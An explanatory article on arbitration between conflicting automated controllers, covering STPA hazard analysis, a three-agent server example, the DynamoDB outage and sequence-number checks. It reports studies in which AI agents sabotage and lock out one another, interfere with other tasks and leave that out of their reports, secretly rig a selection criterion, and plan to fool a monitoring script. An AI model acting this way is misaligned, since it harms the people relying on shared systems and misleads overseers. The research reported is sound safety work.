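# Arbitration schemes for resolving conflicting commands from several automated controllers

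## What it means for automated controllers to give conflicting commands

In the control of machines and computer systems, arbitration means deciding which of several conflicting commands takes effect. It is needed whenever more than one controller can act on the same thing. For example, a pilot and an automatic braking unit may share one set of wheels, two behaviours of a robot may share one pair of motors and, more recently, several AI agents may share one cluster of servers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Most arbitration rules predate these agents and come from robotics, aviation and computing. Their designers had simpler and more predictable controllers in mind.

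### The control loop

A controller is anything that observes a process and issues commands to change it. The controlled process is the machine, service or resource that the commands act on. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the hazard analysis method STPA, describe the relation between the two as a loop. The controller holds a process model, its internal picture of the state of the process, and a control algorithm uses this model to select a command. The command changes the process, and feedback from sensors updates the model.

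One of their examples is the brake control unit of an airliner, which receives the speed of each wheel. When the speeds indicate a skid, the unit's model changes to "skidding" and its algorithm pulses the brakes. The unit can detect a skid only through the measured speeds, so a faulty sensor or a late reading can make the model wrong even when the algorithm runs as designed. Course slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* name an incorrect process model as a frequent source of accidents, and list conflicting commands from a second controller as another cause of unsafe control.

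The airliner's flight crew is such a second controller, since it can also apply the brakes and can switch the unit off. The crew and the unit have separate models of the aircraft, built from different feedback, and each changes the process that the other is observing. Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the loops can show that a design lets several controllers send conflicting commands to one component, with no way to detect or resolve the conflict.

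Conflicting commands can cause harm even when no component has failed. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller on the ground gave conflicting advice. One pilot followed the system and the other followed the controller. Leveson (2012) writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that they would have avoided the collision if both had followed the same source, whichever it was. She also repeats a figure that Leplat took from a study of the steel industry, which found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although such areas made up only a small percentage of the total. The figure is second-hand and comes from one industry, so it is better evidence that shared control is dangerous than of how dangerous it is.

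### When commands conflict

Two or more commands conflict when the process cannot carry them all out, or when together they cause harm that none of them causes alone.

The first half of this definition can be tested precisely. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that need a resource another task already occupies. Suppose the resource has capacity *C*<sub>R</sub>, the running task uses *C*<sub>A</sub> and the new task needs *C*<sub>B</sub>. A conflict exists when *C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub> > *C*<sub>R</sub>, or when the combined use slows the new task below what it requires. For resources with no meaningful capacity, such as a lock or a network port, a conflict exists when two claims cannot coexist. *ClashBench* adds a causal condition. The new task must succeed while the resource is free, fail or fall short while the running task holds it, and succeed again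 after the release. Two programs that share a disk with room for both are therefore not in conflict.

Harm is harder to detect when it arises only from a combination of commands. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured such a case on a live cluster under Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. One agent had to restore the correct software image on every service that ran a faulty one. Another had to prepare a "canary" of one service, a copy that would later take a small share of live traffic as a trial. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed. About four and a half seconds into the run, the canary agent read the service's still-faulty image, and a second and a half later it created the copy from it. Two seconds after that, the repair agent fixed the three services on its list, which did not include the canary. Both agents reported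 success, but the cluster now held a canary with the faulty image.

If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up with the correct image. The agents never wrote to the same object, so a check that only compares the targets of commands would have allowed both agents' commands. Finding such conflicts requires a hazard analysis of the whole system.

### Three agents and one server

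Suppose a company runs a web service on a cluster of servers, and three AI agents each have permission to start, stop or isolate any server in it. The cost agent is meant to cut spending, the reliability agent to keep the service responsive, and the security agent to contain intrusions. Each agent issues a command about server 7 at the same moment.

| Agent | Feedback | Process model | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
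| Cost | Server 7 has had little load for an hour | Server 7 is idle and costs money | Shut it down |
| Reliability | The other servers are near their limits | Server 7 has capacity to spare | Send it more traffic |
| Security | An unfamiliar login on server 7 | An intruder may control server 7 | Isolate it from the network, but leave it running as evidence |

No two of these commands are compatible. A shutdown would erase the server's memory, including part of the evidence, and remove the capacity that the reliability agent is trying to use. More traffic would send customers to a machine that an intruder may control. Yet all three process models may be accurate. The cost agent and the reliability agent both start from the low load on server 7 but issue opposite commands because they have different goals, so better sensors would not resolve their conflict.

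The set-up is simplified but plausible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions Microsoft's Azure SRE agent, which responds to incidents across an organisation's infrastructure. The report also concludes, from consultations with a selection of companies, that deliberate coordination between agents is still rare. Organisations have several agents but seldom connect them, and the agents interact, if at all, through shared documents, calendars and code. On that evidence, three unconnected agents installed by three teams seem more likely than three carefully designed to work together.

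### Arbitration and its five rules

An arbiter is the component, agent or person that applies the arbitration rule. In a simple example from *Control Arbitration*, an MIT robotics lecture (O'Reilly, 2005), each of a robot's behaviours issues a motor command such as "left", "back" or "stop", and an arbiter passes one of these commands to the motors.

Fixed priority ranks the controllers in advance, and the highest-ranked active controller prevails. Layering, which derives from Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture for mobile robots, runs the controllers in parallel and lets one override another's signals. Voting selects the command that enough controllers support. A designated authority is one controller that decides for all the others, permanently or for a set time. Escalation passes an unresolved conflict to a person.

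Each of these rules needs a safe default, which is what the process does until a decision is made. For server 7, a designer might choose "keep running, accept no new traffic". That default destroys no evidence, but the server still costs money to run and takes no load off the overloaded servers.

### How a scheme can fail

An arbitration rule can pick sensible winners and still fail as a mechanism. Five terms describe the usual ways.

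| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | One part whose failure alone defeats the whole scheme | The only arbiter crashes, and no command reaches any server |
| Common-cause failure | One cause that makes several supposedly separate parts fail together | An airliner's battery malfunctions, which produces smoke and also cuts the power to the valves that should vent it |
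| Deadlock | Each controller waits for another and none can proceed | Two departments of a steelworks each wait for the other to repair a broken signal |
| Livelock | Controllers keep acting and undoing each other's actions without progress | The cost agent stops server 7, the reliability agent restarts it, and the cycle repeats all night |
| Starvation | A controller's commands lose or wait indefinitely while others proceed | Traffic never drops, so the cost agent's request loses every time |

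The battery case, from Leveson and Thomas, and the signal case, from *Engineering a Safer World*, are both real. Livelock is the hardest of the five to spot from activity alone, because every controller appears active. In a minimal example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, another must set *y* to half of *x*, and each receives a notice whenever the other's number changes. Each agent's correction invalidates the other's last result, so the run never ends, although either agent could finish if it went first.

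The AI company Anthropic describes a similar conflict in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In an experiment, it told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over four hours the agents undid each other's work, sometimes using scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Even the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, which could already have done the damage on a production system.

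### What changes when the controllers are AI agents

A conventional controller responds in a predictable time, uses a small set of commands and behaves the same way from day to day. AI agents differ in several ways, and each difference weakens an assumption behind the older arbitration rules.

The most obvious difference between controllers is speed. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) report that the inner loops of physical machinery run in milliseconds, while a language model takes seconds to minutes to make a decision. They treat the model's response time as a delay, since each command is based on the state of the process when the model started work. For example, server 7 may already be off by the time the security agent's command to isolate it arrives. A failed call to the model has the same effect as a lost command,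 leaving the previous setting in force.

Variable delay also disrupts mechanisms that worked well for robots. In the subsumption robots that O'Reilly describes, an override blocks weaker signals until a timer expires, and engineers tuned the timers by experiment. Such a timer is difficult to tune for a controller that answers in three seconds one time and two minutes the next. Locking also works less well, because a database transaction holds its locks for milliseconds but an agent may hold them for minutes. In the contended tasks of Lyu and colleagues, conventional locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial.

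AI agents also justify their commands in words. O'Reilly points out that the override in a subsumption robot passes or blocks messages without examining their content. An arbiter for AI agents can read the reasons given for a command, and some evidence suggests that language models do part of this job well. When Lyu and colleagues notified agents of a change by another agent, a low-cost model misjudged in only 5% of trials whether the change mattered to its own task.

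An agent's own account of its actions can be unreliable. Xie and colleagues examined runs in which an agent deliberately interfered with another running task and finished its own while the other failed. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent planned to have its program report that it was written in a rival's language, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. A log of what each agent did is therefore better evidence for an arbiter than the agent's explanation. Free text can also cause problems when nothing in it is false. Reid and colleagues warn that a receiving agent may fill gaps in a message with assumptions, and they recommend fixed forms in which an empty field is visible.

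The arbiter also can't count on knowing what each agent is trying to achieve. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), a study of AI agents on a power grid, notes that many classical schemes assume a single coordinator with access to the state of the whole system and every agent's objectives. Agents with different owners may not fully disclose their objectives.

Agents' behaviour also depends on the prompt. Xie and colleagues tested 17 models on 268 conflicts, and in 44.5% of runs the agent completed its own task while the task already running failed. Adding a sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points, while adding one that authorised them to stop local processes raised it by 7.7 points. When the same model faced the same conflict through two coding tools, its decision on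 whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons. Some of that difference may be chance, because most cases had only one run per condition and a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Either way, testing an agent under one prompt and tool gives designers little evidence of how it will behave under another. The benchmark is a stress test, and its rates are not estimates of how often such incidents occur in practice.

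Finally, several agents often run on the same underlying model, and Reid and colleagues list the blind spots and biases they share as a risk factor. When 30 agents on one model started a software project at the same time, Anthropic found that 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and instructions. Still, if the cost, reliability and security agents all run on one model and one of them misreads server 7's logs, the other two are likely to make the same mistake. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among three independent controllers.

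## Listing the commands that can conflict

An arbitration rule can resolve only the conflicts its designer built it to detect, so the designer must first list the commands that can conflict, when they do, and the harm that results. One established way to build this list is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook.

STPA has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the web service with three agents, one hazard is "the running servers cannot carry the current traffic", and another is "an intruder controls a server that customers can reach". Neither mentions an agent, because blaming one this early would narrow the search. In the second step, the analyst draws the control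 loops, with every controller, command and feedback path. In the third, the analyst asks how each command could produce a hazard, and in the fourth, how that situation could come about.

### Four kinds of unsafe command

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. They distinguish four kinds, which they illustrate with an airliner's brake control unit. The unit may fail to brake during the landing roll, brake during a normal takeoff, brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Only the context makes the brake command unsafe, so every entry in the list has to state its context.

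The security agent's command to isolate server 7 can go wrong in the same four ways.

| Kind | Example for "isolate server 7" |
|---|---|
| Not given | An intruder moves from server 7 to the other servers |
| Given when harmful | Server 7 is carrying traffic that the other servers cannot absorb |
| Wrongly timed | The isolation comes after the cost agent has shut the server down and erased its memory |
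| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The isolation ends while the intruder still has a working password, or continues for days after the investigation is over |

The last kind applies only to commands with a duration. If isolating and reconnecting were two separate commands, the analyst would record the same faults as reconnecting too early or too late. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but the list of contexts may still be incomplete because an analyst can fail to think of one, such as an intrusion during a traffic peak.

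The analyst also has to ignore existing safeguards at this stage. For example, a harmful shutdown stays on the list even if a script restarts any server that stops unexpectedly, because the script may be slow or broken. The analyst then turns each entry into a constraint that forbids it, such as "the cost agent must not stop a server that the security agent has isolated".

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes, which can include arbitration itself. Leveson and Thomas note that a correct command may have no effect, or the wrong one, because other controllers send conflicting commands or because the device that receives them uses an incorrect priority scheme. A designer who adds an arbitration rule therefore has to repeat this step with the rule included.

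Leveson and Thomas report that in comparative evaluations, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failed part. They advocate the method, so their claim deserves some caution. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied the four categories to the control of advanced AI systems and found several unsafe versions of each command. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied STPA to the risk that people lose control of such systems.

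### Combinations of commands from several controllers

In basic STPA, the analyst examines one command from one controller at a time. This can reveal conflicts, because the context that makes a command unsafe may include what another controller is doing, but the analyst has to think of that context unprompted. Two extensions make the search for combinations of commands more systematic.

*Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (Placke, 2014) presents the earlier method, developed for systems that separate teams may have designed without coordination. It starts from the lists of unsafe commands that STPA has already produced for the individual systems and guides the analyst to possible conflicts between them. Placke tried it on three driver-assistance systems and found conflicts that would have prevented the systems from working together on the road.

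*Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015), which uses the same approach, lists three controllers that may interfere with each other. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on after the car has stopped, Engine Idle Stop turns the engine off while the car is stationary, and Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle pulls away, Adaptive Cruise Control could command acceleration while Auto Hold is still braking and the engine is off, even though each system is working as its designers intended.

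Placke and colleagues say their method should scale to systems with many controllers because it finds unsafe combinations without listing or analysing every possible scenario. It does this by starting with commands already known to be dangerous in some context. A case study with three systems is weak evidence that the method scales, but it shows that the method can find serious conflicts before anyone builds the combined product.

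*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) presents the later extension, STPA-Teaming, which is designed for teams of people and machines that share work and hand it over to one another. Its basic unit is an unsafe combination of commands. The slides *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) show how the combinations arise. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 cases, from "neither gives anything" to "both give both". Timing adds eight more, such as "the first controller starts its command before the second ends its own".

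If *n* controllers can each give or withhold *m* commands, there are 2<sup>*nm*</sup> possible combinations. The three agents can each start, stop or isolate server 7, which makes 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations. Adding one more server raises the number to 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, without counting differences in timing.

Kopeikin handles this growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction and automates part of the search. As a simplified example, suppose the analyst first ignores who sends each command and considers only which commands reach server 7. The 512 cases shrink to eight, and only the dangerous ones need more detail. If "stop" together with "isolate" is dangerous, the three agents could send that pair in 49 ways. If only the cost agent may stop servers and only the security agent may isolate them, there is one way. Narrower permissions therefore shorten the list and also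 prevent some of the conflicts on it.

The procedure looks for four problems of authority:

- A gap means that nobody acts when someone should. For example, the security agent finishes its investigation and leaves server 7 isolated, while the reliability agent assumes that the security agent will reconnect it.
- An overlap means that several controllers can act on the same thing, as all three agents can on server 7.
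- A transfer is a handover of authority. It can leave both controllers acting for a while, or neither.
- A mismatch arises, for instance, when two agents hold different beliefs about which of them is in charge.

Leveson and Thomas point out that some overlaps may be useful, for example when several operators can abort an operation without going through a chain of command. The analyst therefore has to find out which overlaps can do harm.

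Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a concept in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system is likely to reveal something new, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the method.

The method also covers teams that change during operation. Kopeikin and colleagues describe nine patterns of collaboration, including changes in who belongs to the team, who can communicate with whom and who holds authority. When they sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, systems not yet in service had more complex patterns than those in use, though they caution that the sample isn't representative. AI agents that start and finish within minutes fit the pattern of changing membership well, and the conflict list for such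 a team needs revision whenever a new type of agent joins.

### Direct and indirect conflicts

Conflicts between automated controllers from different developers already occur in mobile phone networks. Under the Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) architecture, an operator can install applications called xApps that tune the radio equipment, each with its own objective. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) note in their review of such systems, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, that xApps can conflict directly or indirectly because they affect shared settings and performance measures.

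A direct conflict occurs when controllers send incompatible commands to the same device. For example, one application might raise an antenna's transmission power while another lowers it. A program can detect such a conflict by comparing the commands' targets and the values they set.

In an indirect conflict, the commands go to different devices but affect the same quantity. Belter and Głąbowski give the example of a cloud manager that minimises computing cost while a network controller minimises delay. If the cloud manager moves a service to a cheaper data centre farther away just as the network controller reroutes traffic to make the service faster, customers may still end up with a slower service, even though each decision is reasonable given its controller's goal.

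Controllers that all do the same thing can also conflict indirectly. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that polled the system about 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. The harm came from the total number of requests, although no request contradicted another.

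To catch indirect conflicts in advance, the analyst has to record which quantities each command affects as well as which device receives it. Otherwise, the conflicts are found only after they cause problems. According to Belter and Głąbowski, existing O-RAN methods rely mostly on fixed rules and may suppress some commands or restore old settings after performance has already dropped.

A list made before deployment can also go out of date while the system runs. Two compatible commands may become harmful together when traffic grows or a third controller acts. Belter and Głąbowski propose attaching to each decision the assumptions it depends on, such as the available capacity and the absence of conflicting actions, and rechecking the decision when one of them changes. They present this as a research direction with an initial formal model, so designers cannot yet rely on it. Even so, writing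 the assumptions into the list takes little effort and helps operators see which changes should prompt a recheck.

### A conflict table for the server cluster

The table below applies these ideas to the three agents. It covers only a few of the possible combinations, and each row includes the context that makes the combination harmful.

| Commands | Context | Type | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost: stop server 7. Security: isolate server 7 and keep it running | Suspected intrusion, low load | Direct | The shutdown erases evidence in memory |
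| Reliability: send traffic to server 7. Security: isolate server 7 | Suspected intrusion, other servers near their limits | Direct | Customers reach an unsafe machine, or their requests fail |
| Cost: stop server 7. Reliability: send traffic to server 7 | Other servers near their limits | Direct | Requests fail |
| Cost: stop server 4. Security: isolate server 7 | The service can spare either server but not both | Indirect, through total capacity | The remaining servers overload |
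| Cost: stop server 4. Reliability: start server 9 | Load close to the level at which both agents act | Indirect, through the number of running servers | The agents keep undoing each other's work, a livelock |
| No agent reconnects server 7 | The investigation is over | Gap | The company pays for a server that carries no traffic |

The conflict in the fourth row is the easiest to miss because each command is safe alone and, as with the canary in the Kubernetes experiment, comparing their targets would not reveal it. In the last row no agent sends a command, so it is not strictly a conflict. The table includes it because an arbiter that chooses between commands can't help when there are none. The remedy is to make one agent responsible for reconnecting the server.

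Not every row needs arbitration. The constraint that the cost agent must not stop an isolated server removes the conflict in the first row. The designer needs an arbitration rule for rows like the third, where a server can be both too expensive to keep idle and too useful to lose, and someone has to decide which consideration prevails.

Commands are harder to list for AI agents than for conventional controllers. A conventional brake controller can send only the commands its designers gave it, whereas an agent with administrator access to a server can do almost anything the operating system allows. The designer should therefore list the commands the agent needs for its task and anything else the agent's permissions would let it do to other agents.

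### Agents in a conflict that nobody had listed

Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same program, unaware of one another, illustrates what can happen without such a list. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, and the program was a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on the server) on a fourth. The target languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript.

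Every model that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing its work, and began to sabotage them while protecting its own contributions. Their methods became more aggressive over time and included removing each other's access to the machine.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, but dozens of runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to the fact that the older models did not consider what the other agents were trying to do. The early lockouts by the Mythos models show that greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful.

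The truces usually began when an agent recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Agents then left apologies in the shared code or notes, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents invented their own arbitration rule, agreeing to test the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to let the others notice. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the backend gracefully. This was a truce, but the losing agents had abandoned their users' instructions under a rule that no user had chosen.

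Anthropic gave the agents contradictory tasks on purpose, so the results do not indicate how often such fights occur in practice. The published comparison is between models, not set-ups, so it doesn't measure how much a warning or an agreed rule would have helped. But the underlying conflict would have been the first row of any conflict table, since three programs in different languages were each supposed to replace the same backend. Preventing it only required someone to choose a language before the work began.

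It would have been harder to predict from the task alone how the agents would sabotage each other, because migrating a backend does not normally involve removing a colleague's access. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* (2026), the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler recommends giving agents only the permissions their task requires and having people approve sensitive actions. In the migration experiment, limiting permissions would not have settled the dispute over the language, but it could have kept the agents from locking each other out.

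## Deciding where a conflict is settled and making the decision hold

An arbitration rule affects only the commands that pass through the point where it is applied. If the cost agent can shut down server 7 by a route that avoids that point, even a good rule has no effect on that command. The designer can put the rule inside the agents, in a gateway between the agents and the servers, or at the device that carries out the commands.

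### Agents, gateways and devices

Putting the rule inside the agents means writing it into their instructions, for example "do not stop a server that the security agent has isolated". This takes almost no work, but it succeeds only if every agent retains and follows the instruction.

Long-running agents can lose such instructions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the record of an agent's work grows too long, most agent software replaces it with a summary, a step called context compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary left out 36.8% of the users' instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of those about what to build. In a programming test that gives the agent three rules once, at the start, about one rule on average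 was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Models differed widely, from 2.73 missing rules per summary for GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, so newer models may well do better.

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens in seven models, using rules such as "never email anyone outside the company". No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after one compaction the agents broke the rules in 30% of cases. The summaries in this test were deliberately short, and longer ones preserved more rules. Most of the damage was to rules specific to one organisation, and arbitration rules are of this kind. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software did not summarise.

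A designer who relies on instructions should therefore put them in the system message. Even then, an agent may read an instruction and disobey it. In the *ClashBench* tests, an instruction of this kind reduced deliberate interference only modestly.

A gateway is a program that commands pass through on their way to the servers. It applies its rules even if an agent forgets them, but an agent can bypass it if it has another route, such as a command line with an administrator's password. Lyu and colleagues built a gateway and had to exclude the unrestricted command line, because a typed command does not declare what it will read or change. Instead, a second agent, which could inspect the system but not alter it, built a specific tool whenever a working agent needed one. After 71 tasks on a test cluster, it had built 25 tools. Agents limited to these tools completed 63 of the tasks, while an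 agent with an unrestricted command line completed 45. The tools also contained hints about which faults to look for, so the restriction itself may not explain the improvement, but the agents could evidently still do their work without the command line.

The device is whatever finally carries out the command. For server 7, the devices are the cluster software that starts and stops servers and the network switch that can cut a server off. An agent can bypass a check at the device only by taking control of the device, so the check should not run on server 7 itself, where an agent with administrator access could turn it off. The drawback is that each device has limited information about other commands. After isolating a server, the switch has no record that the cost agent is about to stop that server.

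In a sensible design for the cluster, the gateway receives all the commands and chooses between them, while each device accepts commands only from the gateway and refuses outdated ones. The designer then has to plan for the gateway failing.

### When nobody chooses a rule

If nobody chooses an arbitration rule, the last command to arrive usually wins, because each command overwrites the previous setting. Suppose the security agent responds to an alarm by closing server 7 to customers. The reliability agent, which read the server's status before the alarm, finishes its reasoning 40 seconds later and reopens the server. This default favors the slowest agent, even though it acts on the oldest information.

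When a command cannot be undone, the first to arrive wins instead. If the cost agent's shutdown arrives first, a later command to preserve the evidence in memory comes too late. In both cases the outcome depends on when the commands arrive, regardless of their importance.

Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks with no coordination between the agents, and only 13% of the trials ended in a state that the agents could have reached by working one after the other. They deliberately chose pairs that would conflict, so this result doesn't give a general failure rate.

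### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

In October 2025, an older command overwrote a newer one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and cut customers off from its DynamoDB database service. The programs that caused the outage were conventional automation, not AI agents, and they had the same goal.

Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it must look up the service's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program kept these addresses up to date. A DNS Planner regularly produced a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic and the share each should get. Three DNS Enactors in separate locations each applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one failed.

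The Enactors' arbitration rule was simply that the newer plan wins. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then updated the endpoints (the names customers use to reach the service) one by one.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the details in a talk. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Every endpoint had a lock that let only one Enactor change it at a time. An Enactor that failed to get the lock waited and tried again. Normally the Enactors took turns failing to get it, but this time one of them failed several times in a row and fell far behind.

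The failure went as follows, using plan numbers like the ones Howard made up for illustration. The slow Enactor picked up plan 110, confirmed that it was newer than the plan in force, and then got stuck waiting for locks. Meanwhile the Planner produced many more plans, and a second Enactor applied plan 145 to every endpoint, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At about the same moment, the slow Enactor got the lock for the main regional endpoint and, relying on a check that was now badly out of date, replaced plan 145 with plan 110. The clean-up then deleted plan 110 because of its age, although it was now the active plan, and this left the endpoint with no addresses.

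The locks worked correctly throughout. A lock prevents two updates from overlapping but does not determine which comes last. The designers had foreseen that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, which seemed harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not expected the older plan to be so old that the clean-up would delete it.

The next update could not correct it this time. With every change, an Enactor also wrote a rollback record pointing to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could restore that plan. The change and the record had to succeed together or not at all. Since the active plan no longer existed, the rollback record would have pointed to nothing, and the code could not handle that. All three Enactors ran the same code, so none could repair the endpoint. Many of the engineers' repair tools also relied on a working Enactor.

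Connections began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am, and customers' connections recovered over the next 15 minutes. Other services that depend on DynamoDB, including the one that launches new virtual servers, had problems into the afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault, and Howard reports that the corrected version was running in every region by 28 October. His team also built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was correct. The code had diverged from that design over the years, so a review of the design alone would have missed the fault.

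### Checking and writing in one step

Checking again immediately before each write shortens the gap between the check and the write but does not close it. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, points out that a program can pause at any moment, including just after its last check, and that a network can delay a command after the program has sent it. He mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

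Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested the repair on a database. When they forced another program's change in between the check and a separate write, 45.5% of trials had unsafe results, the same rate as with no check. When the database checked and wrote in one indivisible step, there were no unsafe results in any situation the check was designed to cover. With changes arriving at random times, the separate check failed in at most 0.2% of attempts. A fault this rare can easily get through testing and then appear after years of normal operation.

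The check therefore has to happen at the device, as part of the write. For the device to recognise an outdated command, every command needs a sequence number that rises over time. The device stores the highest number *h* that it has accepted so far. When a command with number *n* arrives, the device does the following as one step:

- If *n* < *h*, it refuses the command.
- Otherwise it carries out the command and sets *h* to *n*.

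In Kleppmann's example, a program gets permission to write along with the number 33, then pauses long enough for the permission to expire. A second program gets the number 34 and writes. When the first program resumes and sends its write with the number 33, the storage system rejects it because it has already accepted 34, even if the first program hasn't detected its own pause.

The table replays the outage with this rule at the regional endpoint.

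| Event | October 2025 | With sequence numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The fast Enactor applies plan 145 | Plan 145 is active | Plan 145 is active and *h* = 145 |
| The slow Enactor applies plan 110 | Plan 110 replaces plan 145 | The endpoint refuses plan 110, because 110 < 145 |
| The clean-up deletes plan 110 | The endpoint has no addresses | Plan 145 stays active |
| An Enactor applies plan 146 | The update fails | Plan 146 becomes active |

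The result does not depend on lucky timing. The fast Enactor began its clean-up only after it had applied plan 145 everywhere, so from then on no endpoint could have accepted a lower number. The clean-up deleted only plans far below 145, so it could never have deleted an active one. The faulty rollback code would still have needed fixing, since something else might delete an active plan one day. Operators who want to return to an old plan would also have to reissue it under a new number.

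Some network equipment works in a similar way. Under the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.5.1* (2015), a controller that asks to become a switch's master has to send a number, and the switch must discard the request if it has already seen a higher one. The switch checks this number only on requests to change roles, not on every command. After a restart, the switch has no stored number, so it will accept whichever number arrives first. A designer who copies the scheme should store *h* somewhere that survives a restart. OpenConfig's *gNMI Support for Multiple Client Roles and Master Arbitration* requires such a number in every request that changes a device's settings.

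### Sequence numbers for AI agents

Amazon's plans all came from one Planner, which could number them. The three agents on the server cluster have no common planner, but the device can keep a version number for server 7 and raise it by one after each accepted change. Each command carries the version number the agent read with the server's state, and the device refuses the command if the number has changed since then.

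Software, not the agent, should attach this version number. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 commands proposed by three small language models. When the check used the number the model wrote, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because a model sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. When the software recorded the number itself, there were no unsafe writes. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably, but there is little reason to depend on that. The software must also record the number when the agent reads the data. If it adds the current number when the agent sends the command, a decision based on ten-minute-old data will look up to date.

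Version checks block many harmless commands. If someone adds a note to server 7's record, the version number goes up and the device refuses the next command, although nothing relevant has changed. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, a version check blocked 80% of the commands that were still safe after a change or an unrelated event.

The alternative is to attach conditions to the command, such as "stop server 7 only if it is not isolated and its load is below 5%", and have the device test them as it acts. Conditions blocked none of the safe commands. But they protect only against anticipated dangers, and they missed all five that the researchers had left out. The conflict list from the hazard analysis is therefore a good source of conditions.

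Neither check works if the danger involves a different record, as when losing servers 4 and 7 together overloads the remaining ones. Zheng and colleagues studied a similar case, in which one program deletes a file while another adds a reference to it elsewhere. Making the deletion conditional on finding no references still failed whenever the two actions overlapped. Making both programs lock the same record before they checked anything prevented every unsafe deletion in 100 overlapping trials. On the cluster, every command that removes a server from service could lock a shared record of spare capacity.

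After a refusal, an AI agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues compared several refusal messages in cases where no retry was safe. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and then read a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried in 48.2% of cases. Agents that were told which condition had failed, and its current value, retried in 1.6%. The device would stop the unsafe retries anyway, but the more detailed message saves time and computation.

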